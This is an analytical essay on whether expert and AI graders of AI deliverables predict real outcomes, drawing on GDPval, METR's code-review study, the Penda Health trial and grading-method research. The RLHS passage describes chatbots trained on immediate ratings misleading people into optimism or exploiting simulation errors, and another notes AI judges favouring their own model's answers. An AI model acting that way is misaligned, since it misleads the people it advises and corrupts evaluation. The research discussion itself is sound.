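GDPval is the best known of these tests. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. From these they chose 44 occupations that earn the most in total wages and consist mostly of computer work, including law, nursing, mechanical engineering and film editing. Each comparison then takes four steps:

1. A professional turns a piece of work from their own career into a task, which consists of a request, any files the request refers to, and a finished deliverable.
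2. Other professionals review the task at least three times to check that it is realistic and that someone else in the occupation could complete it.
3. An AI model receives the same request and files and produces its own deliverable.
4. Another professional from the same occupation compares the two unlabelled deliverables, names the better one or calls a tie, and explains the choice in writing.

The full set has 1,320 tasks. OpenAI has published 220 of them, five for each occupation, and the average one takes a professional nearly seven hours. Comparing two deliverables takes a grader over an hour, whereas the economists in Feld's experiment spent four and a half minutes on each paper. Each model attempted every published task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying against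 the professionals in 47.6% of comparisons.

The tasks are easier than ordinary work in one respect, because the request usually contains everything the worker needs. A city that commissions a bus report, by contrast, seldom knows exactly what the report should contain, and a good consultant helps it decide. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested requests that averaged 42% of the original length and left out details such as where in the files to find a figure. GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it had trouble working out the context.

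### What 71% agreement means

Two graders who judged the same GDPval deliverable agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie from one and a win or loss from the other as half an agreement. OpenAI's automated grader, built from GPT-5, agreed with the human graders 66% of the time.

The 71% is easier to interpret if we ignore ties and suppose that there are only two verdicts. Call the verdict that most experts would give the usual one, and let p be the chance that a single expert gives it. Two experts agree if both give the usual verdict or both give the other one:

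p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

The solution is p = 0.82, so each expert would match the usual verdict about 82% of the time.

The 82% estimate assumes that every comparison is equally hard. Suppose instead that all experts agree on 42% of comparisons and the other 58% are coin tosses. Two experts would still agree 71% of the time, because 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.71, but a single expert would match the verdict of a large panel only about 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found the most agreement on the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. Difficulty therefore varies, and 82% is probably a little too high.

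Whether extra graders would help depends on why experts disagree. If all comparisons are equally hard, the majority of three experts would match the usual verdict 92% of the time. But if most disagreements are over pairs on which experts have no common opinion, three experts would do no better than one.

Random disagreement between graders has little effect on an average of 1,980 comparisons, except that it pulls every model's win rate towards 50%. It matters much more to a client who relies on one reader to compare two reports. As with the three transport planners, even perfect agreement cannot reveal a mistake that all the graders make.

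### Signs that presentation counts

In the first version of their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.1 excelled at aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 excelled at accuracy. Claude scored higher overall and led on every file type except plain text, where there is little to format and GPT-5 did best. Graders may have rewarded polish, but the plain-text tasks also came from different occupations, which could also explain the difference.

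Patwardhan and colleagues used an AI model to sort the graders' written explanations into types of failure. The table shows how often graders mentioned each type, as a percentage of all deliverables.

| Type of failure | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Missing or wrong content, or wrong file format | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
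| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |

GPT-5 was only half a percentage point ahead of Claude on accuracy, and Claude was slightly better at delivering what was requested. The later version of the paper says GPT-5's strength was following instructions and no longer mentions accuracy. So Claude may have won partly because its work was more complete, not just because it looked better.

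Patwardhan and colleagues conclude from these explanations that factual errors were relatively rare, but the table counts only the errors that graders mentioned. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet may take an hour to find, unlike an obvious flaw such as a chart that runs off the edge of a slide, and a grader who already has a reason to prefer one deliverable may stop looking. In the consulting experiment, graders who did not know the right answer gave wrong recommendations high marks for coherence.

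A further experiment measured how much a better prompt would raise GPT-5's score. The new prompt was mostly about formatting. It included instructions to avoid unusual characters, convert every page and slide into an image, look for text that was cut off or overlapping, and repeat the checks after each correction. The prompt eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The model's win rate with human graders rose by 5 percentage points.

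Some of that gain may have come from better content. The prompt also told the model to check that its work was correct and matched the request. Patwardhan and colleagues also gave the model more access to the web and had another copy of GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts. But the model gained 5 points without new training or knowledge of the occupations, and many of the changes were superficial.

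Defenders of the graders can reply that broken formatting is a real defect. If a black square replaces the hyphen in "3-4 million", the city's finance officer may not be able to tell whether the figure is a range or a misprint. Some clients also ask for good presentation. One GDPval task is to write a procedure for reserving guest accommodation at a golf club in Hawaii. The document must be easy to follow and "professionally branded", so graders have to consider its appearance to judge whether it meets the request.

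This reply is convincing for faults that stop people using a document, but less so for the difference between a plain table and a handsome one. The published results do not separate these two effects. It could help if graders scored a deliverable's content from a plain text version before seeing the designed one, but this would not work for slides or floor plans, where much of the content is in the layout.

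### How serious the losses were

A win rate counts a loss the same whether the work had unattractive fonts or recommended a dangerous dose of a drug. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked other experts to rate how serious the failures were on tasks where GPT-5 had lost to the professional.

In a little under half of the ratings, the new expert found GPT-5's work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". That rating was for work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong if someone used it, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In the remaining 23%, the new expert disagreed with the original grader and thought GPT-5's work was better.

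GPT-5 won about 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. If the ratings are representative, up to 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use and up to 2% were catastrophic. People also make dangerous mistakes, but no one rated the professionals' losing work in the same way, so we can't tell whether 2% is unusually high.

Rare but serious errors can cancel the savings from using AI. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the cost of trying GPT-5 once, having an expert review the result, and having a person redo the task if the result was not good enough. The average task cost $361 when a professional did it and about $307 with GPT-5, including $86 for the review, a saving of $54. If the reviewer missed a serious error in one task out of every 100, the saving would disappear if each such error cost $5,400. A misdiagnosis or a badly drafted contract could easily cost more than that.

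Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The estimate also assumes that AI work is good enough to use whenever a grader prefers it to the professional's. GDPval cannot test that assumption, because nobody used the deliverables or measured any later outcome.

### Scores for current models

Scores on the original benchmark rose quickly. By the time of a 2026 conference poster, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the best model won or tied about 74% of its comparisons with professionals. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), from April, gives higher figures:

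| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

The score table in that announcement does not indicate whether people or an automated grader made the comparisons, so it is safer to treat these figures separately from the human-graded results.

Counting ties as successes also raises the scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists wins alone and wins plus ties as separate measures. A model with 60 wins, 25 ties and 15 losses scores 60% on the first and 85% on the second. The 2026 poster describes 50% as parity with the experts, which is true only if there are no ties. If a fifth of comparisons end in ties, two equally good workers will each score 60% on wins plus ties.

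OpenAI has since stopped featuring this measure in its main launches. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, includes a different test, GDPval-AA, in its tables, and *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, includes neither test in its tables. The available results for the newest models therefore come mostly from GDPval-AA.

The company Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA on the 220 published tasks but uses AI models as judges. In the first version, Google's Gemini 3 Pro compared two models' attempts at the same task and picked the better one, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Version 2.1 uses a panel of judges, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

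The results are Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Like a reward model's scores, they predict how often judges will prefer one model's work to another's, but on a different scale. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means judges should choose the higher-rated model's work 10 times out of 11.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The three are effectively tied, because each rating has a margin of error of about 25 points and a nine-point lead implies that judges would prefer Claude's work to Muse's only 51% of the time.

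These ratings compare the models with each other, not with professionals. Version 2.1 sets its scale by assigning DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600. Claude's rating implies that judges would prefer its work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. That helps in choosing between models but not in deciding whether to replace a consultant.

The measured gap between models also differs greatly between the two tests. On GDPval, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.3%, which is equivalent to a gap of about 175 Elo points if ties count as wins. In the GDPval-AA ratings that OpenAI published in July, the gap was 531 points. The AI judges may be more consistent than the original graders, or they may give more weight to something these two models do differently. The models may also have had different tools in the two tests. Whatever the reason, combining the two sets of scores into one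 trend would be misleading.

AI judges may also be biased. The grades from OpenAI's automated grader matched human grades less often when the work came from OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite research showing that models tend to rate their own answers more highly. A panel of judges from several companies could reduce that problem, but it would not remove a bias shared by all the judges, such as one towards tidy documents.

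Artificial Analysis (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On AA-Briefcase, a test built around projects that would take people several weeks, Astra scored much higher for the quality of its analysis but lower for presentation. It was also far less likely to give false answers on a test of knowledge. Yet Astra scored about 45 points lower than Sol on GDPval-AA, which means that judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time.

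The judges may have marked down Astra, the more accurate model, partly because its work looked worse. But Astra also took 24 steps per GDPval task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its deliverables may have been less thorough. Separate scores for analysis and presentation on GDPval-AA would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Code that passes its tests

A computer can run code and check whether it works, which gives software a second measure that GDPval lacks. SWE-bench Verified uses 500 problems that users or developers reported in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. An AI model proposes a change to the code, and an automated grader tests it. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether the people in charge of such projects would accept changes that pass the tests.

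METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project's code. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, mixed with 47 changes that people had written years earlier and that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change. They either accepted it or sent it back with a reason.

The maintainers approved only 68% of those human changes, but many of the rejections were probably over details, since the maintainers judged the human changes to be, on average, 90% of the way to being acceptable. The people who wrote the code had also originally been able to revise it after reviewers commented, and a project's standards may have changed since then.

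METR adjusted the models' scores by dividing the share of changes that maintainers approved by the 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that pass the tests, even allowing for inconsistency in their decisions.

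The adjustment is reasonable but rough. With only 47 human changes, the true approval rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never approve bad ones. If they approved 10% of bad changes, a raw score of 34% would mean that about 41% of the model's changes were good, instead of 50%.

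The reasons for rejection included poor style, breaking other parts of the program, and failing to fix the original problem. Poor style in code often affects later work, because a confusing program may run perfectly and still take the next person several extra hours to change. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models did.

The tests were much better at detecting bad work than at recognising good work. METR also showed the maintainers a small set of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem for which the tests had wrongly rejected a good change. But a change that passed might still not be good enough. Similarly, checking that a spreadsheet's totals add up can expose errors but cannot show that its assumptions are sensible.

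The study probably makes the models look worse than they would in normal use. They had one attempt and no chance to respond to criticism, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models are much stronger. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that a change include new tests, which made the standard easier to meet.

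METR suspects that similar lessons apply to other benchmarks, including GDPval-AA. But the maintainers also judged the code only at review time. Nobody added the approved AI changes to the real projects or checked whether the rejected ones would have caused trouble. The study shows that two ways of judging code at review time disagree widely, and maintainers are probably the better judges because they know what future work the code will have to support.

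### When clients and researchers are the judges

The *Remote Labor Index*, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses 240 projects of the kind that clients pay freelancers to do, including animation, architecture, game design and data analysis. Evaluators compared each AI agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index appeared in October 2025, the most successful agent completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard.

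A month earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 had won or tied nearly half of its GDPval comparisons. The difference shows how much a result depends on the choice of tasks. Many of the freelance projects were longer than the GDPval tasks and required video, sound or three-dimensional models, which the AI agents of the time handled badly. Models have improved greatly since then, so neither figure describes current ones.

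The index provides no more information than GDPval about whether experts' judgements predict later results. Its evaluators had to imagine whether a client would accept the work, and no client went on to use it. The index may still be a harder test of AI than GDPval, and its lower figure can seem more realistic because the projects came from a real market.

Researchers who have already studied a question are better placed to judge an answer to it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results.

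Two projects are too few to establish a general rate of failure. But the authors had worked on the same questions, so they were more likely than ordinary referees to notice a missing experiment or an unjustified conclusion. They may also have expected the answer to look like their own. To find out who was right about the agents' results, other researchers would have to repeat or build on them, much as Si's team tested research ideas by having people carry them out.

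### What happens after people use the work

Open-source projects record every change, so researchers can see what happens to AI code after maintainers accept it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman and Shihab, 2026) compared code by AI agents and by people in 201 projects. At any given time, a line written by an AI agent was about 16% less likely to be changed than a line written by a person. This finding contradicts many developers' suspicion that projects accept AI code quickly and soon have to replace it.

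This supports the reviewers' decision to accept the code, but a line may also last because nobody uses that part of the program or understands it well enough to change it. When people changed the code, they were fixing a fault slightly more often in AI code (26.3%) than in human code (23.0%). Developers may also give agents simpler jobs, where the code needs fewer changes later.

The comparison also leaves out the changes that maintainers rejected, as studies of funded grants leave out unfunded applications. METR's study covers the decision to accept code, and Rahman and Shihab's covers what happens after acceptance, but they looked at different code. We can't conclude whether ratings predict later faults until someone records both for the same changes.

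Time is another outcome that researchers can measure, and experts can misjudge even whether AI saved them any. In an experiment with the AI tools of early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. Afterwards, the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The result is specific to people working on large projects they knew well, with tools that are now out of date.

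The most ambitious attempt to follow AI work into use took place at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Penda and OpenAI tested AI Consult, a system that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The clinician decides whether to act on the warning. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports the results from 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the system and others did not.

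Independent physicians then rated the care in a sample of visits by checking the clinicians' written records for errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. When patients were asked afterwards how they felt, only about 4% in each group said that they were not feeling better, and there was no clear difference between the groups.

One explanation is that the physicians were rating something that does not matter much to patients. For example, AI Consult may have led clinicians to write fuller notes without improving care as much, and reviewers may find fewer faults in a well-documented visit.

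But the patients' answers are weak evidence against the physicians' ratings, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. If better care reduced the share of patients who do not improve from 4.3% to 3.8%, a study would need about 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Neither group here had that many visits. Some errors also cause harm only later. A patient with undiagnosed high blood pressure may feel well a week after the visit and have a stroke ten years later.

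The Penda study therefore does not show whether the physicians' ratings predict patients' health. The sleeve gastrectomy studies had the same problem, because serious harm was rare no matter which surgeon operated. A trial limited to patients with conditions that often get worse without the right treatment, such as severe pneumonia, would test the ratings more fairly and need far fewer people.

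## How grading could be tied to outcomes

Researchers have tried several ways to make ratings depend less on first impressions and more on how good the work is. Some researchers change what judges look for, or correct their ratings afterwards. Others wait for the result, or simulate it, before anyone rates the work.

### Searching for a particular fault

An expert can say how original a research proposal seems after one reading, but has to search earlier work to find out whether the proposal copies it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 specialists in language technology to presume plagiarism and look for it in 50 AI-written research documents. The documents were 36 new proposals from the system Si's team had built, four proposals the team had published as examples, and ten papers by another automated system. The specialists scored each document from 1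 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches existing work step by step). When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi asked the researchers who wrote the earlier papers whether they agreed.

Those authors confirmed serious copying in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The figure rises to 36% if it includes the cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach them. One of the four published examples renamed an existing paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph", and the reviewers in the original study had not noticed this.

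People who expect plagiarism may also see it where there is none. In four cases the earlier authors lowered a specialist's score by two points or more. The study included no human-written proposals, so we can't tell whether 24% is unusually high.

None of the software tested could replace the specialists in detecting copied proposals. Two AI models recognised copying about 89% of the time when they had both documents, but only 51% and 69% of the time when they had to find the source. The plagiarism detector Turnitin and the academic search tool OpenScholar identified none of the 36 copied proposals they received. Every proposal in these tests was a deliberate copy, so the results don't show how often the software would wrongly flag original work.

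Experts also forget to look for faults they know are important. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), bankers compared pairs of AI deliverables without knowing which models had produced them. When the researchers later asked about specific criteria, many admitted they had missed critical checks, such as whether key spreadsheet values came from formulas or were typed in. A checklist would help with such faults, but whether it helps predict results depends on which faults it lists. Gupta and Pruthi did not test whether the copied ideas worked any worse than the original ones.

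### Scoring style separately

Scoring correctness, usefulness and presentation separately should keep a well-formatted table from making up for wrong numbers. But judges must be able to tell these qualities apart, and whoever writes the criteria must know what good work contains.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers grade answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers instructed an AI model to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision and depth of analysis. On some tasks the lawyers scored the answers against a detailed list of criteria, and on others they chose the better of two. Their choices matched the intended order in 66.9% of comparisons and their scores in 54.2%, where guessing would get half right. Choosing took about two minutes and scoring nearly five. The better and worse answers got the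 same mark on about three quarters of the individual criteria, so the lists missed much of the difference between them.

However, the better answers were usually longer. The researchers ran 300 further comparisons in which they reversed which answer was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Without that part, the lawyers' accuracy would fall from 66.9% to about 56%, barely above the itemised scores. Some of the preference for length may be justified, since thorough legal analysis takes more words. The researchers also labelled answers "excellent" because they had asked for excellent work, rather than because the advice had helped a client.

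Researchers can also let people vote freely and remove the influence of style afterwards, by adding a term to the formula that reward models use:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B + style advantage of A))

The style advantage depends on measurable differences between the two answers, such as length and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The votes determine how much weight each difference gets.

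In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method on chatbots that ten AI agents had trained from the same starting model. Conference visitors and internet users compared the chatbots' answers blind, and the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. A version trained by the chip company NVIDIA scored 1,182 points and the best of the ten scored 1,161, but after the adjustment they were nearly equal, at 1,095 and 1,094. The agents then received the votes and trained their chatbots for three more days. Eight of the ten gained on NVIDIA's version even after the adjustment. The researchers found no relation between these gains and changes in the chatbots' benchmark scores, but a comparison of only ten chatbots could easily miss a moderate one.

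The adjustment can change a ranking considerably. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) applied it to 127,092 votes by members of the public on a French government website. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, including one that fell 48 places and another that rose 43.

But the new order was apparently no more accurate. The raw ranking correlated at 0.72 with a broad index of model capability, compared with 0.64 for the fully adjusted one, and the adjusted ranking also did worse on five of six narrower benchmarks. These differences are uncertain, but they are not evidence of an improvement. Better models may write longer and better organised answers, in which case the adjustment removes part of the evidence that they are better. To test this, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend an experiment that changes the presentation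 and keeps the content the same, as Feld's team did with economics papers.

Experts' ratings may need less correction for style than the public's. *WorldPM* (2025) tested models that predict preferences. Adjusting for style made little difference to how well the models predicted experts' choices, but a substantial difference for those of internet users and an AI judge. The three groups had judged different collections of answers, so expertise may not be the only reason for the difference. AI judges are harder to correct. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) describes a tool that helps them separate the style of a research idea from its substance. The tool generally made them better at recognising substance, but style still influenced some of their scores.

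### Critiques written by AI

An AI critique could point an expert to errors that would take hours to find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, because they often missed different errors.

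The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A planner who relied on such critiques might learn that the bus report's totals are wrong, but not that the report omits the cost of a call centre for passengers without smartphones. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system could have scored well by flagging almost everything.

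Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI reviewers on contradictions that a language model had inserted into papers. People who checked 50 of these contradictions thought 34% fitted badly with the surrounding sentences, but the AI reviewers still did poorly.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists credited AI reviewers with noticing a physiologically impossible heart rate in a real paper, whose authors had put their numbers in the wrong order. Another AI reviewer was the only reviewer to question a paper that described the same device as both unprotected and coated.

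A critique helps only if the expert can tell which of its points are right. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. At those rates, if 10 of 100 assessments were wrong, experts would catch about four of the errors and object to nine correct assessments. Some experts also changed their own ratings for the worse after seeing a planted error.

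*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that a detailed AI critique can cover a lot of evidence but also influence which issues human reviewers notice. If all three planners read the same critique, they are more likely to make the same mistakes. They could avoid some of these shared mistakes by recording one rating before they read the critique and another afterwards. Comparing both ratings with later results would show whether the critique had helped.

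### Rating after the result

Someone who rates advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training a chatbot on immediate ratings therefore rewards it for making people too optimistic. They propose simulating the consequences first:

1. A chatbot advises a customer, played by a larger language model, about three products whose features only the chatbot can see.
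2. The customer decides whether to buy one of them.
3. The simulation reveals the result, such as whether the television has the 8K resolution that the customer needed.
4. The customer compares two such conversations and says which was better, and the developer trains the chatbot on these preferences.

They then tested the method on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Some used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and others used one trained on ratings given in hindsight. Participants questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated it from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

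| Ratings used in training | Rating before the result | Rating after the result | Value of the decision | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Buying a product without the required feature had a value of −1, and buying nothing had a value of 0. The value of buying a suitable product was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum was 1. A developer who had only the immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots were equally good.

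This is the clearest demonstration that the timing of a rating can matter, but the test was easy. The purchases were imaginary, and whether a television has 8K resolution is a simple fact. No simulation could predict as reliably whether older passengers will learn to use a booking app.

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation don't give the chatbot a reason to deceive people, because nothing the chatbot tells the customer affects what the simulation reveals. But training could still teach the chatbot to give advice that exploits those errors. For example, if every simulated passenger owned a smartphone, a consultant trained on the simulation would learn to recommend minibuses everywhere.

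Waiting for the real result avoids that problem but makes ratings depend more on luck. Yang, Chen and colleagues point out that a strong legal brief can fail because the facts are against the client, while a weak one can succeed because the law clearly favors the client. A reviewer who knows the verdict may judge the strong brief too harshly and the weak one too kindly.

### Training on citations

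A developer can also train an automated rater on what happened to earlier work. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, did this with machine learning papers. They first trained a small language model to imitate the reviews and ratings of 16,861 papers. They then trained it further on 5,567 accepted papers, with a reward based on later citations:

target = citations / 5, up to a maximum of 10

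reward = 10 − 1.8 × |rating − target|

A paper with 30 citations has a target rating of 6, so a rating of 6 earns 10 points and a rating of 8 earns 6.4. The model earned four extra points whenever it gave at least 7 to a paper with more than 150 citations.

The test used 2,365 papers that had appeared elsewhere after a conference rejected them, none of which were in the training data. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.61 with citations. Among the 1,000 most-cited papers, the correlation was 0.78 for the model's ratings and 0.49 for the human reviewers'. The 0.61 figure is more useful because nobody can pick out the most-cited papers in advance.

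The reviewers' correlation of 0.49 is also puzzling. Their average rating was 5.32 for the 100 most-cited papers in that group and 5.06 for the 100 least-cited. That gap seems far too small for such a correlation, so the size of the model's advantage over people is doubtful.

The model may have learned what is popular instead of what is good. Simple statistical methods using details such as topic, year and authors reached a correlation of 0.53 on the same 1,000 papers, slightly better than the reviewers. Removing the main text of the papers changed the model's correlation by less than 0.04, so its ratings apparently relied almost entirely on titles and abstracts and are unlikely to have assessed whether the experiments were sound. Fashionable fields don't fully explain the result, because the correlation was still 0.62 after Rasool and colleagues compared each paper's citations only with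 those of papers from the same field and year.

They have not yet tested whether the model can predict citations before they happen, or whether authors could raise their scores by rewriting an abstract. They recommend it only as an optional flag for editors. If editors relied on it more heavily, papers with low scores would get fewer readers and so fewer citations, and the scores would look accurate for the same reason the piano judges' rankings did.

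### A study of work in use

Answering the main question requires a study that rates deliverables before anyone uses them and then measures how they turn out. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) came close. It tested 2,383 students on material for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school, randomly assigned them to an hour with a human tutor, an hour with an AI tutor or no tutoring, and then tested them again. Separately, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 comparisons of lesson plans written by the AI models.

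The experts clearly preferred some models' plans. But students' average gains ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 percentage points across 12 AI tutors, and chance could explain the differences. Students without a tutor gained 7.8 points. In the mathematics sessions, however, students disputed fewer answers from the models whose practice problems the experts had preferred.

These results don't rule out a link between the experts' preferences and learning. There were only 12 tutors to compare, each average had a margin of error of more than two points, and a lesson plan is only part of an hour's teaching. Experts could instead rate the plan each student used, and researchers could compare that rating with the student's progress. That would give hundreds of comparisons rather than 12.

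A similar study could work for other AI deliverables:

1. Researchers choose a kind of work that many people use separately and that produces a measurable result within weeks, such as lesson plans, staff rotas or small software changes. They publish the outcome and the date on which they will measure it.
2. At least three experts rate each deliverable blind. Other people carry out simple checks, such as whether the totals add up, the sources exist and every requested part is there.
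3. The researchers remove only unsafe or unusable work. They choose what to use from the rest by lot, and nobody who uses it knows its rating.
4. On the chosen date, they compare how well the ratings, the checks and the two together predicted the outcome.

Drawing lots keeps low-rated work in the study, which limits range restriction. Hiding the ratings prevents people from trying harder with highly rated work. Choosing the outcome measure in advance prevents them from picking whichever result suits them. The checks matter because a panel is not worth its cost if it predicts no better than a list of simple questions.

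The number of deliverables needed depends on the correlation, r, that the study should be able to detect:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3, where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation. For a correlation of 0.30, z is 0.31 and n is 85.

| Correlation between ratings and outcome | How often the higher-rated of two deliverables does better | Deliverables needed |
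|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 60% | 85 |
| 0.15 | 55% | about 350 |
| 0.10 | 53% | about 780 |

Tracking outcomes only for highly rated work would be a mistake because the study would have to be much larger. In the earlier example, the correlation fell from 0.30 to 0.15 among the top fifth of reports, so the study would need four times as many deliverables. Showing that experts predict outcomes better than the simple checks would take even more, about 640 if the ratings had a correlation of 0.30 with the outcome, the checks had a correlation of 0.15, and the ratings and checks were unrelated. These figures assume that each deliverable provides independent evidence, but ten rotas for the same manager provide less evidence than ten rotas for different managers.

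Three reviews of each of 350 deliverables would be affordable. The total of 1,050 is about half the number of comparisons that OpenAI collected for each model on GDPval's published tasks. At the $86 per review that Patwardhan and colleagues estimated, the reviews would cost about $90,000. Using the work and tracking the results would probably cost more than the reviews, and employers would have to be willing to use some work that experts disliked.

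Better models will have replaced the ones in the study by the time the results arrive, but the results should still be useful because the study tests the experts, whose judgement changes more slowly. Researchers would have to repeat the study from time to time, because developers may train later models to please the same kind of expert.

Some work is too dangerous to use just because it was randomly selected. Nobody should follow a care plan that an expert considers unsafe, so the study could not show how often such warnings are right. Serious failures are also rare. If 2% of deliverables would cause serious harm, a sample of 350 would contain about seven, too few to show whether low ratings predict harm. Researchers could instead plant dangerous faults in work that nobody will use and count how many the experts catch.

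They could also test forecasts without acting on them. A hospital could record an AI system's predictions and the experts' ratings of them, treat its patients as usual, and compare both with what happened. Recommendations are harder to test, because someone has to act on them. The city could try the minibuses on a few randomly chosen routes first, and keep the old buses ready in case older passengers stop travelling.
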